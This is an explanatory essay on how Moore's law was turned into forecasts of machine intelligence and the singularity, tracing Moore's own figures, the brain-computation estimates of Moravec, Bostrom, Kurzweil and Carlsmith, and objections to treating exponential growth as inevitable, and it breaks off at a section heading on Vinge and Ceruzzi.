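# Moore's law as a fixed law in forecasts of the singularity, and the objections to it

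## What did Moore observe, and how did it enter forecasts of machine intelligence?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval, about two years in Gordon Moore's 1975 version. Moore, an American physical chemist, directed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of silicon on which a manufacturer forms many electronic components at once. The most important are transistors, the tiny switches from which engineers build computers. More components on a chip have generally meant more computing for the same money, so people outside the industry began using the observation to predict how powerful future computers would be.

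Some of them also used it to date the arrival of machine intelligence. If computing power doubles on schedule, and a certain amount of it is enough for a machine to match a human mind, a forecaster can use simple arithmetic to calculate the year when machines will have that amount. These forecasts combine two claims, and a reader can accept the first while doubting the second. The first is that computing hardware has improved exponentially, which means that it multiplied by about the same factor in each equal stretch of time. The second is that hardware must go on improving at a known rate.

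### Fifty components, then 65,000

In 1965 the magazine *Electronics* asked Moore to forecast the next ten years of the chip business. Moore recalled in *Moore's Law at 40* (2006) that integrated circuits at the time cost significantly more than the same circuits built from separate parts, and that the military was their main user. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), he set out to show that they would become the cheap way to build electronics.

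Moore's argument began with cost. Packaging was most of the expense of a simple chip, and a package cost about the same however many components it held, so adding components lowered the cost of each one. But each added component could also be defective, and a single defect could ruin the chip. Critics of integrated circuits reasoned that if only 20 percent of transistors came out right, a circuit of eight would work 0.2⁸ of the time, or fewer than three times in a million. If a chip costs F to make and a fraction Y(n) of the chips with n components work, each working component costs F / (n × Y(n)). That cost falls while n is small, reaches a minimum, and rises once the yield drops faster than n grows.

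In 1965, Moore estimated that the cost per component was lowest on chips with 50 components. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, a critical history from 2002, Tuomi reads Moore's graph as showing an optimum of about 10 components in 1962. Moore expected better manufacturing to raise the optimum to about 1,000 components by 1970, at a tenth of the 1965 cost per component.

Moore derived the doubling from another graph, which plotted the number of components against the year. It started with Fairchild's single planar transistor of 1959 and ended with a device of about 60 components that was still in the laboratory. The points lay close to a line representing a doubling every year. Six doublings from one component give 64, and ten more give 65,536, hence the figure of 65,000 components by 1975. Moore was confident about the rate in the short term but called it "a bit more uncertain" over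 the longer term, though he saw no reason for it to change for at least ten years.

Tuomi points out that the article joins two arguments, one about the cost curves and one about chips that Fairchild had made or was making. The two do not quite agree. On the cost curves, the number of components per chip at which each component costs least goes from 10 to 50 in three years, which means it doubles every 15 or 16 months, not every 12. In *Gordon E. Moore*, a *Scientific American* interview of September 1997, Gibbs asked Moore whether he had honestly believed that the trend would last ten years. "I didn't really have any feeling for the precision of it," Moore answered, and he added that his argument had not needed precision. He had wanted to tell customers that in 1975 the cheapest components would be those on very complex chips.

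### From the cheapest chip to the most complex one

Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) broke down the causes of the growth since 1959. Doubling every year, the number of components on a chip had grown about 65,000-fold. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had packed components about 32 times more densely. Together these gave a factor of 640, which left a factor of about 100 for what Moore called circuit and device cleverness, mostly ways to avoid wasting space on the chip.

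The split mattered because little more could be gained from cleverness. Engineers had already removed nearly all the empty space from the newest memory chips, and Moore thought that at most another factor of four remained. Of the 16 doublings since 1959, larger chips and finer lines accounted for a little over nine and cleverness for the rest. Without cleverness, the same 16 years would have brought one doubling about every 1.7 years. Moore rounded this to two years and expected the new pace by the end of the decade. He based the two-year figure on his judgement of which sources of growth would last, before anyone had observed chips doubling at that rate.

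Moore predicted the slower pace correctly, but the slowdown came earlier than he expected. Intel was preparing a series of charge-coupled memories, a dense kind of chip that he thought would sustain the yearly doubling for a few more years. But alpha particles from the packaging material erased stored bits, Intel dropped the line after one product, and the slowdown began at once.

Moore's 1965 forecast was less clearly correct than its reputation suggests. Mollick (2006), a history of how the law took hold, calls it quite accurate. Tuomi calls it wrong because Moore's calculation needed a chip with about 64,000 components and no such chip existed; the one he used as his final data point held 16,384 bits. Both judgments are defensible. The shortfall was a factor of four, or only two doublings out of sixteen, which is good for a magazine forecast but less impressive as confirmation of a law.

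In 1975 Moore also changed what he was plotting, without announcing it, from the chip with the lowest cost per component, his subject in 1965, to the most complex chips that anyone could buy. He was open about this in *Are We Really Ready for VLSI?* (Moore, 1979), where he described the curve as an envelope and said that most new circuits fell well below it. (VLSI, or very-large-scale integration, meant chips with more than about 100,000 components.) Few of the products that Intel had introduced in 1977 and 1978 came near what he called the "Moore's Law" limit. The graph had no points between 1965 and 1968 because the industry could not think of sellable products that complex. Moore was also unsure what to do with the next generation: "Beyond memory, I haven't the slightest idea".

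Moore's graph circulated without these qualifications. Carver Mead, a professor at the California Institute of Technology, had coined the name "Moore's law" in the mid-1970s, and Robert Noyce, Moore's partner at Intel, brought the idea to general readers in two articles in 1977. Mollick shows that Noyce reprinted the graph but changed its label. Where Moore had written of "complex integrated circuits", Noyce's caption in *Science* referred to circuit complexity in general. A reader would have thought the graph showed the complexity of all chips growing without a break for almost twenty years. Mollick concludes that "Moore's law" was the name for a succession of different laws.

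### From components to computing power, and the 18 months

A count of components is of little use to forecasters of machine intelligence, who need to know how much computing a given sum will buy. Tuomi traces how people extended the law to cover this. They first applied it to the processing power of a chip, which also depends on how many operations the chip performs per second. Then they applied it to the power of whole computers, although memory, disks and software need not improve at the same pace. By the 1990s many writers took the law to mean that computing power at a fixed cost, or price-performance, doubles every 18 months. Price-performance depends on markets as well as engineering. Tuomi grants that any of these claims might be true, but each needs its own evidence because none follows from a count of transistors.

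The figure of 18 months came from Moore's colleague David House, an Intel executive. He reasoned that if transistor counts doubled every two years while chips also ran faster, computer performance would double in about 18 months. "House said 18 months, not me," Moore insisted, according to the news report *Moore's Law to rule for another decade*, which put the true figure for computer power at around 20 months. Other people applied House's figure to transistor counts, and that version became standard. Tuomi found it in an IBM press release, in the work of several economists and, in April 2002, on Intel's own website. The industry's joint planning document for 2001 defined Moore's law as a doubling every 18 months but based its own near-term microprocessor forecasts on a doubling every three years.

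A difference of a few months in doubling time compounds into a large difference in growth. Over a decade, a quantity that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold. At 18 months it grows a hundredfold, at two years 32-fold and at three years tenfold. Tuomi calculates that over the four decades for which people often claimed the law had held, a one-year doubling time produces about 100 million times as much growth as a three-year doubling time.

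By the end of the twentieth century, people used "Moore's law" to describe almost anything that grew exponentially, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil had included chips in a broader claim, his law of accelerating returns. Moore took this with good humour, telling an interviewer, "If Gore invented the Internet, I invented the exponential" (quoted in Tuomi).

### The argument that turns chips into a date

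Writers who carry the trend over to machine intelligence use a few terms that need explaining.

A *timeline forecast* is a prediction of when AI will reach a stated level, such as holding a conversation as well as a person or doing every job that people now do. Two forecasts that use different levels may both be right even if their dates are decades apart. The date can be a single year, a range or a set of probabilities. Giving even odds of human-level AI by 2040 is a much weaker claim than saying it will arrive in 2040.

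The *singularity* is a supposed point at which machine intelligence makes technological change too fast for people to follow or predict. The word comes from mathematics, where it can mean a point at which a quantity grows without limit, as 1/x does when x approaches zero. An exponential curve has no such point, because a quantity that doubles every two years is finite at every date, and no year on the curve differs in kind from the one before. Moore's law therefore cannot be used alone to date a singularity. A forecaster also needs either a threshold of computing power at which the singularity would begin or a reason for the doublings to come faster.

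An *intelligence explosion*, a feedback loop in which AI systems design better AI systems, faster each time, would be such a reason. If the first redesign took two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, any number of redesigns would fit within four years, and the pace of progress would grow without limit as the end of the four years approached. But the four years start only when machines become good enough to do the designing, and the forecaster still needs a timeline to say when that will be.

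The argument that supplies one from hardware has four premises:

1. The computing power that a fixed sum buys doubles at a fixed and known interval.
2. A known amount of computing power matches the human brain.
3. Enough computing power yields intelligence, so a machine that matches the brain in this respect will also match it in ability, at once or soon after.
4. The date can therefore be calculated: count the doublings between present machines and the brain, and multiply by the doubling time.

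The fourth line is a conclusion, but it also assumes that only hardware determines the timing. Premises 2 and 3 concern brains and software, so chip data cannot settle them. Premise 1 relies on the broadest version of Moore's law, which concerns price-performance. Moore's papers of 1965 and 1975 contain neither that version nor the 18-month interval often attached to it. If matching the brain takes twenty more doublings, roughly a millionfold increase, machine intelligence is 30 years away with an 18-month interval and 40 years away with a two-year interval.

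Premise 1 is *deterministic* in that the forecaster makes three assumptions about the rate of doubling. The first is that the past doubling time will hold until the forecast date, although Moore changed his own figure after ten years. The second is that the rate doesn't depend on what people choose to do, as if chips would improve on schedule even if nobody paid for the factories. Moore disagreed, and told Gibbs that the trend had become something of a self-fulfilling prophecy because companies knew they had to stay on the curve to remain competitive. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of the law at Fairchild and Intel, goes further and describes the law as a tool that Moore designed, partly to sell chips and outdo rival firms. The third assumption is that the rate is certain. The forecaster may be unsure about the brain or about software, but enters the doubling time as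 a single number without error bars, so the final date doesn't reflect any doubt about it.

Forecasters can still extrapolate from Moore's law. The physicists Friedman and Hanbicki (2021), in *Prolegomena To Any Future Device Physics*, prefer to call it a regularity rather than a law, since it is an observation made in hindsight and extended on the assumption that the conditions behind it persist. A forecaster who acknowledges this, names the conditions and gives a range of doubling times has used the trend without the deterministic assumption. A forecaster can also make that assumption without believing in *technological determinism*, the much broader view that technology develops by its own logic and society follows. Some may fix the doubling time only because it simplifies the calculation. Their dates are then no better supported than those of someone who thinks the growth inevitable,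 because both calculations use the same fixed doubling time.

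## How does a doubling time become a date for machine intelligence?

Counting the doublings between present machines and the brain takes one line of arithmetic:

arrival year = starting year + doubling time × log₂(computing power required ÷ computing power available)

The fraction at the end is the gap between the existing machine and the one the forecaster is waiting for. Its base-2 logarithm, log₂, is the number of doublings needed to close that gap. A factor of eight takes three doublings, a factor of a thousand takes about ten, and a factor of a million takes about twenty.

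The forecaster has to choose every input except the starting year, which nobody disputes. The computing power available depends on whether the forecaster has a supercomputer or a home computer in mind. The computing power required is an estimate of what a brain does. The doubling time depends on which past period the forecaster measures and whether the future will resemble it.

### Moravec's retina

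In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's computing power from that of the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He chose the retina because engineers had already programmed robots to do a similar job. By his account, a human retina makes about a million detections of edges and motion ten times a second, and a robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina would therefore take 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or a billion instructions per second, which is 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he put the brain at 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

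Moravec checked his figure for the brain against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had special chips that did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of that figure. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support for the figure, since Moravec had no separate measurement of that fraction.

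The largest supercomputers of 1998 could already do a few million MIPS, which left a gap of less than a hundredfold. Moravec set them aside because he saw no reason to use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available. He expected humanlike machines to make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. If a dollar bought the same amount of computing in either kind of machine, going from $20 million to $1,000 would require about 14 more doublings.

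Moravec reported that the doubling time fell within fifty years from two years in the decades after the war to 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s. He concluded that the hardware would arrive in the 2020s, and in home computers before 2030. In 1990, he wrote, 1 MIPS cost $1,000, so computing power at that price still had to grow by a factor of 100 million, which takes 26.6 doublings. Counting from 1990, those doublings would end in 2017 at 12 months each, in 2030 at 18 months, and in 2043 at two years. Only a doubling time between 12 and 18 months gives a date in the 2020s.

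His earlier forecasts show the same dependence. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled that in the early 1970s he had put the brain at 10¹² operations per second by counting its switching operations. In the mid-1980s he scaled up an estimate for the retina by the number of neurons, which gave 10¹³, and predicted a $10,000 machine of that power by about 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he scaled up by volume instead, because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones. That gave 10¹⁴, and he predicted a $1,000 machine of that power by about 2030. The third forecast required ten times the computing power of the second at a tenth of the price, which adds 6.6 doublings. The date hardly moved, because newer data showed the cost of computing falling faster than he had thought.

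### Bostrom's two brains

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom ran the calculation twice, with a low and a high estimate of the brain's computing power. The low estimate was Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second. For the high one, he multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses per neuron (the connections through which neurons signal to one another), 100 signals per second at each synapse, and 5 bits per signal, and gave the product as 10¹⁷. He started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which ran at 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second.

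The low estimate left a 67-fold gap, or six doublings, which Bostrom expected to close in 2004 with a 12-month doubling time and in 2008 with an 18-month one. With the high estimate, the dates were about 2015 and 2024, which fit the unrounded product, 2.5 × 10¹⁷, better than the 10¹⁷ he printed. The longer doubling time delayed the low-estimate date by four years and the high-estimate date by nine, because it added six months to each doubling and the high estimate needed more doublings.

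Bostrom did not fully trust the trend for his later dates. He thought Moore's law probably had little predictive power more than fifteen years ahead, or after about 2012, and that anyone forecasting further should study what is physically feasible and accept a wider range of dates. In a 2005 postscript he noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so hardware had met the low estimate within the period he predicted, but that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have followed. By 2008 he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

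### Kurzweil's shrinking doubling time

Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, counted connections as Bostrom had, with different numbers: 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection, or 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. His treatment of the doubling time was more unusual. He plotted the speed that $1,000 had bought across 49 calculators and computers of the twentieth century and found a doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Instead of picking one of these, he fitted a curve on which the doubling time itself keeps shrinking. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, then

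log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) / 100) − 11

The curve implies a doubling time of about four years in 1900, 14 months in 2000, 11 months in 2023 and 8 months in 2049. Kurzweil used it to predict that $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain around 2023, and that one cent would buy it around 2037. By about 2049, $1,000 would match ten billion brains, his figure for the whole human race. He also assumed that from 2000 onwards the calculations would run on circuits specialised for neural networks, at least a hundred times cheaper than ordinary ones, and estimated that this assumption brought his dates forward by about six years.

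Much of the forecast depends on the doubling time getting shorter. On the curve, $1,000 bought 2.5 billion calculations per second in 2000. Matching one human brain would take about eight million times as much, or 23 more doublings. If the doubling time had stayed at its 2000 value, $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of one brain in 2028 instead of 2023, and that of the whole human race in 2068 instead of 2049. With 18-month doublings, the two dates would be 2034 and 2084.

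Kurzweil derived the shape of the curve in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He assumed that computing power is proportional to what people know about building computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Those two assumptions give exponential growth with a constant doubling time. To make the doubling time shrink, he added a third assumption, that spending on computing also grows exponentially. Like a simple extrapolation, his forecast is deterministic, but its doubling time shrinks on a schedule fixed in advance, with spending assumed to grow at a constant rate.

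Kurzweil still needed a threshold to date a singularity from this curve. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of the argument in his book, shows how he got to 2045. He predicted that in the early 2030s $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world would spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so each year's new machines would perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second, roughly as many as all living human brains. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy that much, and a year's output would be a billion times the human total. The arithmetic gives no reason to put the singularity at a billion rather than a thousand or a trillion. The book's appendix also gives about 2049 as the date when $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, a few years after the singularity it is supposed to support.

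### How much computing does a brain do?

All three writers used one number for the brain, or at most two. Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, and found no consensus. He measured computing power in FLOP/s, floating point operations per second, where an operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers. In his summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he argued that asking which number is "equivalent" to a brain is like asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. He instead asked how much computing would be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. That minimum might be much lower than an "equivalent" figure.

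Carlsmith gave most weight to an estimate based on counting the signals between neurons. The brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and he thought a neuron most plausibly fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, far less often than Bostrom or Kurzweil had assumed. At those rates, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second. He allowed 1 to 100 operations for the effect of each signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thought that learning plausibly fits within the same range and that the brain's other chemical and electrical signals add little, but he called many of these questions very open.

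The second method, Moravec's, scales up from a part of the brain that machines can imitate, in this case the retina. Carlsmith objected that the retina does much more than detect edges and motion; it also anticipates movement and adapts to different light, for example. The scaling factor is also uncertain. The brain is between a thousand and a million times the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use, so Moravec's retina figure implies anything from 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more closely need far more computing, which scales up to 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰, but Carlsmith treated these estimates as weak evidence because such networks may use many more operations than the task requires.

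A third method estimates an upper limit from the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit of information. An ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary FLOP/s. The brain may not work by ordinary operations, so this limit is not certain. Carlsmith also mentioned a fourth method, which compares how fast brains and computers move information, but he did not vet its estimates. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough for the task, and that the chance of needing more than 10²¹ is less than 10 percent.

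Six years later, estimates still differ. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, while *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶, from a literature that it places between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.7 × 10¹⁸, and about 6 × 10¹⁸ by a second method. Much of the difference from Carlsmith comes from the firing rate. The paper's first calculation assumes that neurons fire as fast as their recovery time permits, 1,000 to 2,000 times a second, while Carlsmith used an average of once a second or less. The right rate depends on whether the aim is to match what the brain could do at its limit or what it usually does.

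Estimates of the computing power needed to copy a brain in detail vary much more than estimates for matching its abilities. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) cites hardware requirements from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second, figures that go back to a 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom. The range is so wide because biologists have not settled which details of a brain a faithful copy must include.

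Full-scale simulations don't settle how much computing power is needed to match a human brain. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion simplified neurons and 100 trillion synapses on a Chinese supercomputer, which sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. That figure is the machine's speed, and a simulation can run slower or faster than a living brain. The model also matches a brain's size and broad wiring, but that is no evidence that it matches anything a person can do. More importantly, the processors ran at roughly 1 percent of their combined peak of about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, because the work consists largely of passing tiny messages and fetching scattered data from memory. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise find that the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammal brains are not raw processing power but memory and the links between processors, both of which the date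 formula leaves out.

It also leaves out the computation needed to create the software. In machine learning, engineers train a system by running it repeatedly on data and adjusting it. One image classifier in Carlsmith's report needed about 10¹⁰ operations to label a picture and about 10¹⁹ to train. A machine fast enough to run a humanlike system may therefore be far too slow to train one. Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used his brain figures to estimate the training requirement instead.

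### A factor of a thousand against six months

The brain estimates affect the date less than one would expect from how widely they differ. Closing a ten-million-fold gap, close to the one on Kurzweil's curve in 2000, takes 23.3 doublings. The table gives the wait at four doubling times, first for this gap and then if the brain estimate is off by a factor of a thousand in either direction.

| Doubling time | Gap of ten million (23.3 doublings) | Brain needs 1,000 times more (33.2 doublings) | Brain needs 1,000 times less (13.3 doublings) |
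|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 23 years | 33 years | 13 years |
| 18 months | 35 years | 50 years | 20 years |
| 2 years | 47 years | 66 years | 27 years |
| 3 years | 70 years | 100 years | 40 years |

The forecast wait is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings needed, which depends on the logarithm of the brain estimate. Raising that estimate by a factor of a thousand adds ten doublings, however large the gap was to begin with, whereas an error in the doubling time affects every doubling. A forecaster who assumes a doubling time of 12 months when it is really 18 will be wrong by nearly 12 years. To be that far off through the brain estimate alone, with a correct doubling time of 12 months, the forecaster would need an estimate that was wrong by a factor of about 3,000.

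Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that errors of orders of magnitude in his brain estimate would shift the prediction by "a relatively small number of years". His 2005 appendix gives 10¹⁶ calculations per second for imitating the brain's functions and 10¹⁹ for simulating each neuron and connection in detail, and his curve rises from the first figure to the second in under nine years. Bostrom similarly said that a tenfold error would add three to five years. But these delays are short only if computing power grows quickly. Ten extra doublings take ten years if it doubles annually and thirty if it doubles every three years.

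A defender of these forecasts could reply that people know the doubling time much better than they know the brain, so the brain estimate may still add more error to the date, even though the date is less sensitive to it. That depends on how much of the brain one thinks a machine must copy. Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ spans 13.3 doublings, which take 13 years at a one-year doubling time and 27 at two years. Kurzweil found doubling times of both one and three years in the twentieth-century data, and moving from one to the other changes the wait to close a ten-million-fold gap by 47 years, so the doubling time matters more within Carlsmith's range. It does not matter more across the emulation range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰, which spans 50 doublings and would take half a century even at one per year. Moravec and Kurzweil both dated their machines by the functional kind of estimate, which requires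 less computation and for which the growth rate matters more.

In both kinds of error, the doublings are assumed to continue. Suppose instead that computing power doubles every year for ten years and every three years after that. The gap of ten million then takes 50 years to close instead of 23. If growth stops altogether after the ten doublings, machines will be 1,024 times as powerful, but a gap of almost ten thousand will remain and the formula will no longer give a date. Even if the forecaster had overestimated the brain's computing power a thousandfold, the machines would still fall short by a factor of ten. The only way to reach the original target through hardware would be to buy more hardware. Moravec's $1,000 robot brain would then cost nearly $10 million, about half the price of the supercomputer that he thought nobody would tie up to imitate one person.

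## Why have some writers held that the growth is inevitable?

Forecasters who counted doublings assumed the doublings would continue, and several writers have argued that they would, whatever anyone decided. Part of their evidence is that computing improved exponentially long before Moore drew his graph, on machines without chips. *Moore Evermore in Computer History* (2015) points out that before 1965 none of the people who built those machines knew they were on a predictive curve, and that neither the Great Depression nor the world wars changed its long-term course much. Perhaps, then, something deeper than the plans of chip companies produced the curve.

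### Five technologies on one curve

In 2001 Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when transistors would be a few atoms wide and manufacturers could shrink them no further. But he regarded the integrated circuit as the fifth technology to continue a much older trend. The first was the electromechanical calculator, which he traced to the machines that tabulated the US census of 1890. Engineers then used relays (switches that an electromagnet opens and closes), as in a British codebreaking machine of the Second World War. After that they used vacuum tubes, as in the computer that the broadcaster CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election, then separate transistors, and finally integrated circuits.

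Kurzweil claimed that each technology follows an S-curve, growing exponentially for a while and then levelling off at a ceiling, while the series of technologies as a whole keeps growing exponentially. He called this overall pattern the law of accelerating returns. In *Making AI Inevitable*, a study of such arguments, Fisher and Severini (2025) describe it as a cascade in which each S-curve is steeper than the one before.

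A series of S-curves does not necessarily add up to an exponential. Suppose each technology improves performance a thousandfold before it levels off, and a successor takes over every 20 years. A thousandfold improvement is about ten doublings, so performance doubles every two years. If one technology offers only a tenfold improvement, the doubling time over its 20 years is six years. If a technology offers a thousandfold improvement but its successor arrives ten years late, the doubling time over those 30 years is three years. For Kurzweil's law to hold, future inventions must arrive on time and leave enough room for improvement. His own curve, on which the doubling time shrinks, requires each technology to be replaced sooner or to offer more improvement than the one before.

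He expected this because of feedback. In a short statement for Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he recalled that engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, whereas they now use computers that work out many details of the next generation automatically. The growing expenditure he built into his curve was also feedback, since he expected more cost-effective computing to attract more investment.

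Engineers use computers to design computers, but how much this helps is less clear, and the form of the growth depends on it. With constant spending, Kurzweil's derivation amounts to dS/dt = kS, where S is computing power and dS/dt is its growth rate, which gives exponential growth. But if each advance is harder than the last, the rate might be proportional only to the square root of S. Then dS/dt = k√S, S eventually grows with the square of time, and each doubling takes longer than the one before, even though every machine still helps to build the next. Kurzweil therefore needs evidence that the feedback is strong enough to produce exponential growth, and his main evidence is the historical curve that the feedback was supposed to explain.

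Kurzweil, who called the singularity our "destiny", also saw computing as part of a much longer history, in which technology continues biological evolution and each stage supplies the methods for the next. The first steps of life took billions of years, *Homo sapiens* evolved over hundreds of thousands, and by 2001, he thought, a fundamental change in technology took only a few years. Fisher and Severini recount that he later extended the pattern back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang and forward to an intelligence that spreads from Earth and reorganises the matter of the universe for computation.

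The more broadly the law is applied, the harder it is to tell what is supposed to be doubling. For computers, it is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, which anyone can check. For technology as a whole, Kurzweil said that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and predicted that the twenty-first century would contain about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. His figure follows if the first decade counts at twice the starting rate, the second at four times, and so on, which gives a total of 20,460 years. By this calculation, the 2010s contained 40 years of progress, but no one can check that because a year of progress has no defined measure.

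The American historian Henry Adams had made a similar extrapolation a century earlier. According to Fisher and Severini, he derived a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904 from the doubling rate of coal extraction, extended it to human thought, and predicted that progress would come to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, which did not happen. Like Kurzweil, he applied the growth rate of a measurable quantity to one that people could not measure.

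### Kelly's inevitable course

Kevin Kelly, a former editor of *Wired* magazine, made a more careful case in *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, published in about 2009 in The Technium (his word for all technology considered as one system). He opened with a chart of record air speeds that the US Air Force drew up in 1953. According to the account he quotes, the chart implied that a craft could reach orbital speed within four years, which hardly anyone then believed. The Soviet Union put Sputnik into orbit in 1957.

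Kelly's own figures make this less impressive. He gives 6.8 kilometres an hour for the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903 and 1,215 for the record at the end of 1953, which is about 7.5 doublings in 50 years. Orbital speed is roughly 28,000 kilometres an hour, or another 4.5 doublings, which at the same pace would have taken until about 1983. To get 1957, someone had to assume that the doublings would speed up, and the past records alone could not show by how much. Aircraft didn't stay on the trend either. Kelly says later in the essay that they are not getting faster at an exponential rate.

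Kelly argued mainly against the view, held by both Moore and Mead, that the trend continued because the industry believed in it. He replied that such curves often begin before anyone knows about them. Magnetic storage began to improve exponentially in 1956, almost a decade before Moore's article and 50 years before anyone formulated the trend as Kryder's law, named after Mark Kryder of the disk maker Seagate. When the biophysicist Rob Carlson first published his curves for DNA technology, reviewers objected that they knew of no evidence that the cost of sequencing was falling exponentially. And Kurzweil's curve went back to about 1900, before there was a computer industry.

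Kelly considered whether these other curves might be by-products of better chips. Carlson told him that most of the savings in DNA work came from new methods, cheaper chemicals and running many reactions in parallel, so an end to Moore's law would make little difference. Kryder told him that disks and chips relied on different physics and manufacturing, and that one could stall while the other went on improving. If both men were right, several industries arrived at exponential improvement more or less separately, and the chip industry's plans can't explain all of the curves.

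Kelly thought these technologies had smallness in common. Shrinking a transistor makes it faster, cheaper and less power-hungry at the same time, so engineers seldom have to trade one advantage for another. Skyscrapers and aircraft, by contrast, need correspondingly more energy as they get bigger. He concluded that any civilisation that discovered microelectronics, on any planet, would find the same advantages in shrinking and get at least 25 doublings from it, as many as he counted on Earth.

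He did not think the speed was inevitable. IBM had increased the density of data on its disks by about 25 percent a year for some 35 years. When smaller competitors began to catch up, the company ordered its engineers to reach 60 percent, and from the late 1990s the industry's rate exceeded 100 percent, cutting the doubling time from about three years to less than one. In telecommunications, the cost of carrying a given amount of data had halved every 79 months until about 1993, and then, with deregulation and new fibre-optic technology, every 12 months. Moore said that chip manufacturers had similarly "changed the slope" by moving from a new generation of production technology every three years to one every two.

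Kelly therefore separated the course of the trend, which he considered inevitable, from its slope, which he thought depended on economics. A society's computing power might double every month or every decade, depending on its population, wealth and supply of engineers. A reader could accept Kelly's argument about the course and still not know when machine intelligence would arrive. Closing a ten-million-fold gap between present machines and the brain would take less than two years if computing power doubled every month and 233 years if it doubled every decade.

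### What happened to solar cells and hard disks

Kelly argued that belief alone could not make a technology improve exponentially, and he used solar panels as evidence. Like chips, they contain silicon, and investors would have welcomed a halving of their cost every two years. Yet their price, he wrote, had been falling for two decades "but not exponentially". Hard disks were one of his examples of a technology that did improve exponentially. Under Kryder's law, the amount of storage that the same money buys grows by 40 percent each year.

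In the decade after he wrote, solar modules and disks nearly swapped rates of improvement. The price of solar modules fell by about nine-tenths, halving roughly every three years. Disks also got cheaper, but by much less than the nearly thirtyfold gain that ten years at 40 percent would have brought. The historian Cyrus Mody wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* that by the fiftieth anniversary of Moore's article, futurists and economists were applying Moore's law to solar energy.

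Kelly could reply that money had changed the slope of solar prices, as his theory allows. Governments had subsidised solar power heavily, and manufacturers had greatly expanded production. But if a burst of spending can turn a slow decline into an exponential one, the slow decline of 2009 was not evidence about the nature of solar cells, and Kelly could not fairly use it against the people who credited belief and investment. Solar prices also count against his explanation from smallness, because a solar panel has to be large enough to catch sunlight, and its price fell exponentially anyway.

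Kelly's examples can't show that exponential trends usually last, because he acknowledged that he had looked for exponential improvement. The technologies he collected doubled their performance every 8 to 30 months, but he accepted that most technologies don't improve exponentially. Steel does not get exponentially harder, and car engines do not go exponentially further on a gallon. Some trends broke even within chip-making. Kelly recounts that Moore, in a 1975 speech, made fun of extrapolation by projecting that the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips would be almost two metres in diameter by 2000. The discs reached 300 millimetres.

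Kelly expected the growth in transistor counts to level off. He thought engineers would then find another measure to improve, such as the speed of operations or the number of connections, so Moore's law, "redefined", would never end. He is probably right that engineers will always find something to improve. But if defenders of the law can pick a new measure after growth in the old one slows, no slowdown can count against the law. A timeline forecast needs one measure, fixed in advance, that stays relevant to machine intelligence until the forecast date.

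### Vinge's certainty and Ceruzzi's provocation

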